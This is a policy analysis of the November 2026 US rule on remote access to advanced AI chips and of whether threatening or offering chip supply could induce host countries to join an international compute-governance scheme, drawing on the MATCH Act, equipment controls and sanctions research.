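*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Its main provision, § 744.24, requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give such companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance).

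The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. BIS adds up what all restricted companies receive, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit.

WilmerHale points out that § 744.24 does not exempt American operators abroad. The US cloud company in Osaka would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer, just as a Japanese company would. The Brazilian developer could go on renting there without a licence unless it was training a model for a Chinese company, which BIS treats as indirect access.

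#### What 12 million TPP can do

A data centre goes over the limit of 12,000,000 with 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which count for 15,832 each. It also goes over with 334 B200s or 223 B300s. National Law Review estimates that five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would be enough.

TPP can also show how much training this allows. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak speed, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could do it in about half the time.

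A Chinese developer could still do useful work below the limit. A site at the limit could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in just under four months. Reaching South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, so the limit makes the largest runs impractical at any one site. The Osaka site has 13 times as much computing power as the limit allows.

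The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of the size of its training runs. A Chinese company could use 700 H100s for three years without triggering it, while one that used 5,000 for an afternoon would trigger it. Under a training-compute threshold, the first customer would be the greater concern, because it could do far more computation in total.

Spreading the work across several sites does not necessarily avoid the limit. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, but would have trouble using them for one large run, because connecting them might make them count toward the limit together.

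At roughly 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, 758 chips need less than 1 MW, and satellites can reliably find only sites more than ten times that size. Enforcement will therefore have to depend on paperwork, so BIS has put much of the burden on suppliers. If a supplier ships without resolving a red flag about a data centre's customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of customers could require one, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

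Besides exempting recommendation systems, the rule leaves out data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Under § 744.24, a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka without a licence could therefore rent them in Ohio without one. Other US laws may prevent this, but Japanese operators could fairly complain that the rule favours their American competitors.

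#### Data centres that already serve Chinese customers

Operators that were already above the limit may "face future export restrictions" if they have no licence by the February 2027 deadline. BIS will decide each application on its merits but has not explained what it will look for. According to Legal 500, it is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting when the 90 days run out.

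That uncertainty could influence operators as much as the rule itself. An operator that expects to need new chips in 2027 may drop its Chinese customers before the deadline, since losing one contract would probably cost less than losing access to Nvidia's chips.

#### Special rules for six countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. If the Brazilian developer wanted its own H100s in São Paulo, its supplier would have to apply to BIS, but the developer can rent the same chips in Osaka without asking the US government for permission. The Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

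According to National Law Review, BIS considers how effective the host's export controls are and how well the host cooperates with BIS on enforcement when it decides these applications. This gives the five governments a reason to act against smuggling, but BIS has not said what they would have to do to get off the list.

Suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on chips for American recipients, giving the type and number of chips, their destination and the companies involved. These reports will give BIS a partial register of new chips in those countries. The host governments would find the same information useful for their own registers, and sharing it would take the United States very little effort.

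The UAE has better terms because the Commerce Department eased its controls on the country in July 2026, and the November rule kept the arrangement. A deal that involves anyone who is not preapproved still needs a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve the application. The limit on Chinese customers also applies to preapproved recipients.

Neither the UAE nor Malaysia regulates large training runs, so AI safety law cannot be the reason the UAE gets easier access to US chips than Malaysia. The comparison suggests that a host country does better by negotiating its own deal with Washington than by regulating AI well.

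#### The threat to host governments

Most of the rule binds companies, but BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from these countries, downgrade them in the export-control system or require new licences for chips, and may also blacklist the companies involved. The import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to AI, such as a country's furniture or clothing exporters.

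A government that wanted to avoid these penalties would have a strong reason to introduce the customer checks that a compute scheme also needs.

The rule also affects foundries such as TSMC, which now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is too weak to need a licence when its designer comes from China, one of the five listed countries or certain other places. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers could face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A country that designed its own chips to avoid American controls would still have to find a foundry to make them.

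### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company exports nothing because it sends its customer no chip, software or technology.

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's support for the bill makes it awkward for the agency to claim that it already had enough power.

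BIS now relies on its authority over the chips. That authority looks fairly secure for new shipments, because BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods. If Nvidia knows that a chip bound for Osaka will serve a restricted customer, BIS can require a licence before the chip leaves Taiwan.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user, and BIS says that starting to serve a large Chinese customer changes the chip's use. But an operator could reply that it still owns the chips and is still renting them out.

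The licence requirement is hardest for BIS to justify for services that began before the rule, because neither the chips nor the customers have changed. Operators must get a licence to continue these services, but WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition the licence would lift. A court could well ask what an operator had done that required a licence.

BIS's second argument is that the 2023 restriction already covered such rentals where more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power went to a restricted company. It advises anyone who broke the restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", which seems fair because BIS had long said that cloud services were exempt.

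The procedure may also attract a challenge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for public comment. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could still change the text. The government may also be divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all.

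A successful lawsuit would give a foreign operator only limited help, because BIS could still refuse licences for future shipments or put the operator on the Entity List. A company that expects to replace its chips every few years has to stay on good terms with BIS, whatever a court decides about the chips it already has.

### What the rules asked of host countries

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
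|---|---|---|
| Where chips needed a licence | Worldwide, with exemptions | About 45 countries, plus data centres above the limit for restricted customers |
| Limit on computing power | 790 million TPP for most countries through 2027 | 12 million TPP for restricted customers at one site or linked sites |
| Duties of operators | Security standards and limits on where approved operators could build | Customer checks, and a licence to serve restricted customers above the limit |
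| Requests to host governments | Alignment with US controls, in return for a larger allocation | Effective export controls, and no tolerance of evasion |
| AI safety rules in the host country | Not required | Not required |
| Outcome | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 | In force, with its legal basis in dispute |

The Diffusion Rule's published conditions were about theft, ownership and diversion, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as rewarding destinations that accepted "safety and security mitigations". The October 2024 programme's promise that technology would be "safe and secure" was likewise about protecting what the United States had sent.

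In the November rule, BIS mentions dangerous uses of AI, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, only to explain why restricted countries should not have the computing power. The summaries by Holland & Knight and National Law Review describe no duty on a host to test models, report large training runs or admit safety inspectors. An individual licence could contain such a condition, but licences are confidential, so a host could not learn about it from the published rules.

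The United States could probably use the same legal powers for safety. BIS could restrict the use of chips for training runs above 10^26 FLOP unless the developer had passed certain tests. Suppliers would then have to ask data centres about the size of their customers' training runs as well as the customers' nationality. If a court accepted that a new use of an installed chip counts as a transfer, the rule could cover existing data centres too.

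Such a rule would still not apply to chips inside the United States, so Congress would have to pass a matching domestic law.

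## Whether a threat to withhold chips would bring hosts into a scheme

A US threat to withhold chips would probably persuade most host countries to register sites and check customers, but would be unlikely to make them accept a cap on training. The United States does not appear to have made such a threat for the sake of AI safety, so the evidence comes from related disputes. The most relevant are American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan over chip-making machines, and an order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two AI models.

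The argument that the threat would work has six premises:

1. The host needs chips that the United States controls.
2. It cannot find a substitute in time.
3. It believes that the United States would withhold the chips, even though this would hurt American companies.
4. Joining the scheme would cost it less than losing the chips.
5. The United States can tell whether it is complying.
6. If it complies, it will not lose the chips anyway.

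### When a host would comply

A simple calculation combines these premises. Let L be the host's loss if the United States cuts off its chips, and C the cost of complying with the scheme. Let p be the chance of a cut-off if the host refuses to join, and q the chance of a cut-off even if it complies.

A host that refuses expects to lose p × L. A host that complies pays C for certain and still expects to lose q × L. Complying is therefore the better choice if C + q × L is less than p × L, or in other words if

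(p − q) × L > C.

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and p is 0.5. If q is 0.1, complying reduces the host's expected loss from 50 to 10. That saves 40 for a cost of 20, so the host joins. If q is 0.35, complying saves only 15 and the host refuses. The threat is equally believable in both cases, but in the second the host has too little assurance that it will keep its chips if it complies. With these numbers, the host stops complying once q reaches 0.3.

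The cost of complying, C, matters just as much. A host would comply only if the gap between p and q were at least C divided by L. The costs in this table are invented, and L is still 100.

| What the scheme asks | Cost to the host (C) | Gap needed between p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chips and customers | 2 | 0.02 |
| Foreign inspectors | 20 | 0.2 |
| A cap that stops most of the host's planned business | 70 | 0.7 |

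If p is 0.5, even a fully credible American promise would not make this host accept the cap, because the gap can't be larger than p. The host would accept reporting even if it had little faith in American promises.

The calculation simplifies a lot by treating a government as a single decision-maker that cares only about expected losses, and nobody can measure p or q. It still helps show what a particular event changes. For instance, a supplier that behaves erratically may frighten hosts that refuse, but it also worries hosts that comply.

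### Dependence on US chips

Almost every country that wants large AI data centres needs chips under US control. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one company, as Belfield points out, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that lost access to American chips would have far fewer other suppliers to turn to than one that lost access to nuclear equipment.

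A country with modest plans would lose less from a cut-off. Its companies could also rent chips elsewhere, as the Brazilian developer does in Osaka. A cut-off would therefore damage a host's data-centre business more than its use of AI, unless the United States also stopped other countries from renting chips to the host's companies. The November 2026 rule blocks such rentals only for companies from China and other restricted countries.

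China is the obvious alternative supplier, but it has few chips to spare. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's entire output in 2026 would be roughly 2.5 per cent of the world total. A host that wanted 5 per cent of the world's new chips would need about twice that output, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips too.

Huawei's output is also hard to increase. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older ASML machines, and only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

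Other suppliers seem even further from offering an alternative. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that strict US controls could help European and Israeli chipmakers present themselves as more neutral. That could matter eventually, but CSIS puts the cost of designing a new AI chip at more than $500 million, and TSMC would probably have to make it, which would put it under US control too. Most hosts will have no real substitute for US chips for the next few years.

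### New chips and installed chips

A cut-off stops deliveries of new chips but leaves the installed ones running, so it harms a host mainly by making it fall behind as others add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a host that started with 5 per cent of the total and got no new chips would have 1.5 per cent after one year and less than half a per cent after two. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would still have 2.5 per cent after the first year.

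A host that was cut off would still have a lot of computing power, even though these figures make the threat look powerful. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, a 5 per cent share is a million. Spread over ten sites, those chips could complete ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP every month, so a cut-off would do little to enforce a fixed limit on training.

A threat to withhold chips is strongest against hosts with large plans and few chips. Abu Dhabi's existing cloud is tiny compared with its planned campus, so a cut-off now would deprive the UAE of nearly all the computing capacity it hopes to build. A host that has already filled its data centres with chips could wait longer for Washington to change its policy.

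Hosts can also buy early if they expect a cut-off. Chinese companies did this with ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, older lithography machines that can still make advanced chips. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, Hindustan Times reports, and by one estimate the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. AI chips become outdated sooner than lithography machines, so a stockpile would protect a host for less time.

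Lithography machines need regular maintenance from their manufacturer, a weakness that AI chips mostly lack. A US bill on chip-making equipment, as first proposed, would have denied ASML's Chinese customers maintenance, software updates and spare parts, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A data centre also relies on its chip supplier for software and replacements, but it could probably keep most of its chips running for years without the supplier's help.

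The United States could make installed chips easier to threaten. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a similar way to detect diversion. The version that CSIS analysed would also have officials study features that slow a chip down, but would prohibit features that could disable chips without due process. A remote off-switch would greatly increase L, but it would make American chips riskier to buy. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have had second thoughts about, partly because its software gives the United States some control over it.

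### Whether the United States would carry out the threat

Withholding chips may hurt the United States less than it seems. As long as advanced chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell chips withheld from one country to customers in another. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, once a major market, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Few other hosts buy enough chips that losing their business would be a serious problem for Nvidia.

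American cloud companies would suffer more because they run many of the data centres abroad. If the United States stopped Amazon and Microsoft from sending chips to a host, it would punish two of its largest companies. It could exempt them, as it has in Malaysia and four other countries, but the host would then keep receiving chips in American-run data centres. The host would lose less, making the threat less effective.

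The United States has often changed its policy on export controls, which is another reason to doubt the threat. Calcara says it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again within months, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In September 2025 it proposed extending its controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need, and after Trump and Xi met in October both countries suspended their measures for a year.

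China could push back because it had something the United States badly needed. Malaysia and the UAE cannot retaliate to the same degree, so they have more reason to take an American threat seriously. They could still hope for a deal, though, and a government that sees restrictions lifted in return for a fee or a trade concession may decide to offer money instead of regulating its data centres.

Japan's experience with South Korea shows how a supply threat can hurt the supplier. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on chip-making materials sold to South Korea, during a dispute over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Calcara reports that Japanese suppliers then faced delayed approvals and lower demand, and that production shifted elsewhere. South Korea did not give way at the time. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed a settlement.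 South Korea could replace some of the materials more easily than a host could replace Nvidia chips, but the case suggests that a cut-off can last for years without producing the policy the supplier wants.

### The equipment controls of 2019 to 2024

The Netherlands and Japan have given the United States much of what it asked for on chip-making equipment, mostly after private negotiations. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The United States couldn't block the sale itself because the machine contained too little American technology, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a partisan newsletter. American officials instead raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister and showed his government an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

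In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China. Those companies did not want to lose customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so the US government asked both countries to adopt similar rules. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's most advanced DUV machines in September. Neither country named China in its rules.

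The United States then restricted some sales of two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its own controls and took over the licensing of those machines. The Amuse on X article fairly cites this as proof that flexible pressure works, since the Dutch government regained control over a Dutch product and the United States got the restriction it wanted.

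These cases give some support to using chips as leverage, but a compute scheme would be a harder test. The United States was asking two close allies to restrict sales to a country that all three regarded as a security concern, not to regulate their own AI companies. Belfield attributes allied support for the chip controls partly to shared worries about China and a wish to stay close to the United States, so it is hard to know how much any threat contributed.

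The Dutch and Japanese controls also cost less than they might have, so C in the calculation was fairly low. China bought more from ASML after the 2023 controls because the company could still sell it older machines. The Dutch government has resisted the MATCH Act, a bill that would cover most of those older machines, far more than it resisted the 2023 controls.

The Netherlands has also learned that complying with one American request does not prevent the next. It restricted one type of machine in 2019 and more in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 Congress proposed to restrict most of the rest. A host asked to register its chips might reasonably expect later requests to admit inspectors and then to accept a cap. It would then weigh the threat against the burden of meeting all these requests, which could be much greater than the burden of a register alone.

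### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would turn the pressure on allies into law. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making allies a deadline to match American restrictions on China. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own restrictions to their machines. The original deadline was 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

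The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered on 22 April allowed 240 days. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the process would work like this:

- US officials would identify the machines and Chinese factories to restrict, and start negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law.
- After 120 days they would tell Congress how the talks were going and whether allies needed further incentives.
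- By day 240 they would have to certify that every ally had adopted equivalent controls, or list the allies that had not.
- The Commerce Department would then have to restrict exports from the listed countries, for example by claiming authority over the machines or controlling the American parts inside them.

The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking real steps to comply. It could not use the extension to accept weaker rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) records that the committee approved the bill that day.

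In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act had not yet become law. Lawmakers had also softened the proposed ban on servicing restricted machines, so that companies would need American permission to service them.

#### How allies responded

The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act because of its effects on sovereignty and on ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

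Four days later EU trade ministers discussed the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Afterwards the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies. Sjoerdsma was more conciliatory than he had been in parliament. He welcomed the Americans' willingness to keep talking and suggested the administration could choose not to apply the law.

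The threat could still work despite these objections, because governments often object in public while they negotiate, and a firm refusal may get them better terms. But the Dutch and the EU object strongly to the method even though they already restrict some of the same exports. A compute scheme that asked for similar or greater concessions would probably be better received if its members had negotiated the rules together.

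Publicity also makes it harder to give way. In 2019 the Dutch government could let a licence lapse without admitting that it had yielded. If it adopted the MATCH Act's controls in 2027, everyone would know that it had done so under an American deadline.

#### Fixed penalties and flexible relief

A legal deadline makes a threat more believable, because officials who would rather avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands would have to act instead of postponing a decision. A similar law for a compute scheme would raise p, the chance of a cut-off after refusal.

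The Amuse on X article argues that a fixed rule would weaken the president in negotiations, since he could not accept a partial concession or trade it for something else. This is a good objection, because a host might, for example, offer a full register of chips but refuse inspectors, and American officials would probably want the freedom to accept.

The House text gives allies less certainty about relief than about punishment. If an ally adopted the required controls after the United States had extended its own, American officials "may" lift the American controls. If officials later concluded that the ally had weakened its rules, they would have to restore those controls within 60 days. A similar law for chips would make the threat believable but leave relief to the discretion of the government of the day. Congress could fix this by requiring relief once a host met published conditions.

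### The cost of complying and the problem of proof

How much a host gives up by complying depends mostly on which duties a scheme includes. Many operators already have to check their customers under the November 2026 rule, so even a slightly believable American threat would make it worthwhile for hosts to accept that duty. A country like the UAE would give up far more by accepting a cap.

Other countries can make it harder for a host to join. China's new penalties for companies that obey foreign sanctions, for example, could force a host with many Chinese customers to choose between losing American chips and losing Chinese business. A safety scheme that applied the same rules to all developers should provoke less retaliation than one aimed at China.

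The United States also needs to know whether a host is keeping its promises. Inspectors could check declared sites, but finding undeclared sites is much harder. Tracking chips would help against smuggling. According to Eastland, Nvidia has announced that its neocloud customers outside the United States (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) will have to use software that can locate processors for US government audits.

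Knowing where a chip is gives little information about how a customer uses it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A user might fake the location signal, and a chip might fail to respond because its owner has switched it off. A safety rule would also need information about the size and content of training runs, which a location check cannot provide.

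The threat is weaker if the United States misses cheats or wrongly accuses honest hosts. Suppose it cuts off every host it believes is cheating. If it catches 60 per cent of cheats (p = 0.6) and wrongly accuses 15 per cent of honest hosts (q = 0.15), then with L at 100 and C at 20, honesty saves the host 45 and costs it only 20. If it catches only 40 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 25 per cent of honest hosts, honesty saves just 15, so the host would do better to sign the agreement and cheat.

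The United States and Europe already disagree about who is complying. Šefčovič defended the EU's export controls as effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026), but the MATCH Act's supporters in Congress think allied controls leave serious gaps. A compute scheme would have the same problem if each side judged the evidence for itself. An international inspectorate could reduce the problem if the United States accepted its findings.

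### Whether complying keeps a host safe

The clearest recent warning is the US government order, received by Anthropic on 12 June 2026, that barred foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and led the company to switch them off for everyone. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

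Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access to the models began to resume on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The cut-off had lasted 19 days.

Allied governments were alarmed and then asked for better access. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not rely on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", CEPA reports. Some G7 leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel like the one EU officials supported.

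The order concerned models, so it does not prove that the United States would suddenly withhold chips from an ally. A host's installed chips would also keep working, whereas Anthropic's users lost the models at once. But the order came from the department that controls chip exports, and it affected allies whatever rules they had adopted. US rules also let officials revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out. A host would be right to conclude that q is above zero.

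The effect on compliance is less obvious, because a sudden cut-off unrelated to a host's conduct could also affect hosts that refuse to join the scheme, and so raises both p and q. Suppose every host has a 35 per cent chance of an arbitrary cut-off, and refusing adds a separate 50 per cent chance of a deliberate one. The total chance of a cut-off after refusal is then 67.5 per cent. Complying still lowers the risk by 32.5 percentage points, enough to justify a cost of 20 when L is 100.

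Arbitrary cut-offs may do more damage over time by encouraging hosts to depend less on the United States. If the same host reduced its loss to 50 by finding other suppliers, complying would save it only about 16 and it would refuse. Finding other suppliers takes years, but the European reaction to the June order suggests that governments are willing to pay for it.

Cutting off a host that has complied would weaken the incentive to comply, because it would raise the risk of losing chips for hosts that follow the rules without raising it for those that don't. A host might fear that, even if its data centres followed every rule, the United States would withhold chips to gain leverage in a tariff dispute or to protect an ally from an international court. The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor make this fear reasonable.

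A promise from the current administration would offer only limited reassurance. Chavez describes the basic problem as permanent power and temporary restraint, because export-control laws remain in force while a new president can reverse an executive order in a day. His example of a stronger commitment is GPS. The United States deliberately made civilian signals less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build its future satellites without the ability to do so. A chip supplier could similarly leave out any remote off-switch to reassure its customers, although it would then give up a means of enforcing the scheme.

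### What research on sanctions suggests

There is much more evidence on economic sanctions than on chip controls. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that governments most want to use sanctions against adversaries, who are the least likely to give in. An adversary expects more conflicts and fears that conceding in this one will weaken it in the next. An ally worries less about this, so it is more willing to concede, but the government making the threat has less reason to punish it.

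By this logic, chip leverage should work better on Japan or the UAE than on China. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls fit that prediction fairly well. The MATCH Act may show the limits of that prediction, because an ally that expects repeated demands shares some of an adversary's worries.

Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) examined American attempts to change other countries' trade and regulatory policies. He found that many cases ended at the threat stage, often with larger concessions than imposed sanctions produced. A target that expects to give in has reason to do so before it suffers any harm. Studies that count only imposed sanctions therefore miss many successful threats.

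In February 2026, for example, the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day, Chavez recounts, the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order that had revoked its licence, and went into liquidation. The Treasury never completed the measure. MBaer was already in trouble, though, and a government can survive without chips much longer than a bank can survive without dollars.

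The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers threats as well as sanctions, and its latest version has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. In a substantial number of them, the target gave way at least partly before any sanctions began. But many of the cases are ordinary trade disputes between friendly countries, where the demands were often small. They are therefore better evidence on whether a threat would get hosts to accept customer checks than on whether it would get them to accept a power to shut down data centres.

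All such data also omit threats made in private, and governments tend to threaten when they expect to succeed, so a high success rate does not mean that any given threat would work. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In a well-known study, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues put the rate at about a third of cases. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes from an earlier edition of that study and accepted only five.

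In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that many global networks depend on a few central points, and that a government with legal authority over one of these can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The chip supply chain fits the theory well because the United States has both the laws and the companies. The theory explains who can make a threat but doesn't show how often threats succeed. Farrell and Newman also expect that using this power often will make other countries look for alternatives.

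Any host negotiating over chips will know that compliance did not protect Iran from renewed American sanctions. Pressure, including Iranian banks' loss of access to SWIFT in 2012, helped to produce a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 under a new president and restored its sanctions.

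### What hosts could do in return

An American threat to withhold chips is less believable when the host can hurt the United States in return, because American officials have to consider the response. Among countries whose leverage comes from a single company, the Netherlands has the strongest position because it is home to ASML. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need ASML's machines to build new factories for advanced chips, including the factories that the United States wants on its own soil. IO+ reports that some critics of the Dutch government describe ASML as Europe's best geopolitical lever and think the government should have used it more.

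Using that power would be slow and costly. If the Dutch government withheld new machines, existing factories could keep making chips, much as a host could keep using chips it had already installed. Withholding maintenance would take effect sooner. But ASML would lose its most important customers, and it relies on American parts, including light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego. The House version of the MATCH Act lists control of such parts as a way to restrict foreign machines. Each country could badly damage the other's chip industry, so neither threat is fully believable and a negotiated deal is more likely.

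Japan could have a faster effect in some areas, such as photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. Chip factories use them up constantly and buy them mostly from Japanese companies, so a cutoff would disrupt production much sooner than withholding a new machine would. But Japan would hardly start such a dispute with its main ally over a duty to register data centres. Its control over materials is more useful for getting a say in the rules.

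The EU has a legal tool for these disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which came into force in December 2023. It applies when another country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to do so, to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The European Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. A qualified majority of member states must then agree that coercion is taking place. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts.

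The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition, because it would restrict trade to make the Netherlands adopt particular export controls. A threat to withhold chips unless Germany accepted American inspectors would probably fit too. The EU could complete its first steps within the 240 days that the House bill allows. Using the instrument against American cloud companies would be harder, because European governments and businesses depend on their services. The instrument may be most useful in letting the Netherlands respond as part of a market of 27 countries. Sjoerdsma said after the November meeting that his counterparts had agreed to treat the ASML dispute as a European problem.

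Chinese chips give smaller hosts a little bargaining power as well. A government could announce a project with Huawei to remind the United States that American chips are not its only option, even if it expected few chips from Huawei.

Export controls also strengthen Chinese alternatives to American chips over time. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese companies' share of chip-making equipment sales in China has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. These companies still cannot make machines as good as ASML's. If they succeed in the 2030s, hosts could lose much less by refusing an American demand. The threat would then be weakest just as better algorithms made smaller data centres more important.

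## Offers of chip access in return for rules

The United States could also offer hosts a secure supply of chips in return for accepting rules. An offer may work where a threat would not, but only if the host expects the United States to keep its word. The published terms of American offers so far deal with theft, smuggling and Chinese access, and include no commitment by hosts to regulate large training runs.

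A host that complies with a threat saves (p − q) × L, where p and q are the chances of a cut-off if it refuses or complies and L is its loss from a cut-off. A believable promise lowers q. If the offer also brings a new benefit worth B, the host should accept when

(p − q) × L + B > C,

where C is the cost of complying. With L at 100 and p at 0.5, even a perfect promise was not enough to justify a cap that cost the host 70. An extra benefit worth more than 20 would make that cap acceptable.

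That benefit varies by host. Japan and most EU countries can usually buy advanced chips without a US licence, so a promise of access would mainly protect them against future restrictions. Malaysia and Indonesia have needed licences for most purchases since November 2026, so removing that requirement would help them immediately.

The US government can promise not to block a sale, but Nvidia decides which customers get chips when there are too few. Guaranteeing a quantity would therefore also require a contract with Nvidia.

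### What makes a promise hold

Chavez has written the most detailed proposal for limiting American cut-offs. He is mainly concerned with cloud and AI services, but his rules would also work for chip deliveries:

- The United States could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, a serious security breach or stealing model weights.
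- It would normally give notice, name the legal authority it was using and let the partner fix the problem first. A faster procedure would exist for narrowly defined emergencies.
- It would try lesser steps before a full cut-off, such as slowing a service down or supervising its handover. AI systems that essential public services rely on would keep running even then.
- If it restricted a whole model or service, it would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that met the concern.

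These protections would cover only allies and trusted partners that kept security commitments of their own. Chavez proposes writing the rules into individual deals first and having Congress make them law later.

Suppose US officials suspect that a Chinese company is using the Osaka chips through the Brazilian developer. Under Chavez's rules, they would tell Japan what they suspected and which law they were relying on. Japan might have 60 days (an invented figure) to check the operator's records and have the account closed, and Nvidia could keep delivering chips in the meantime.

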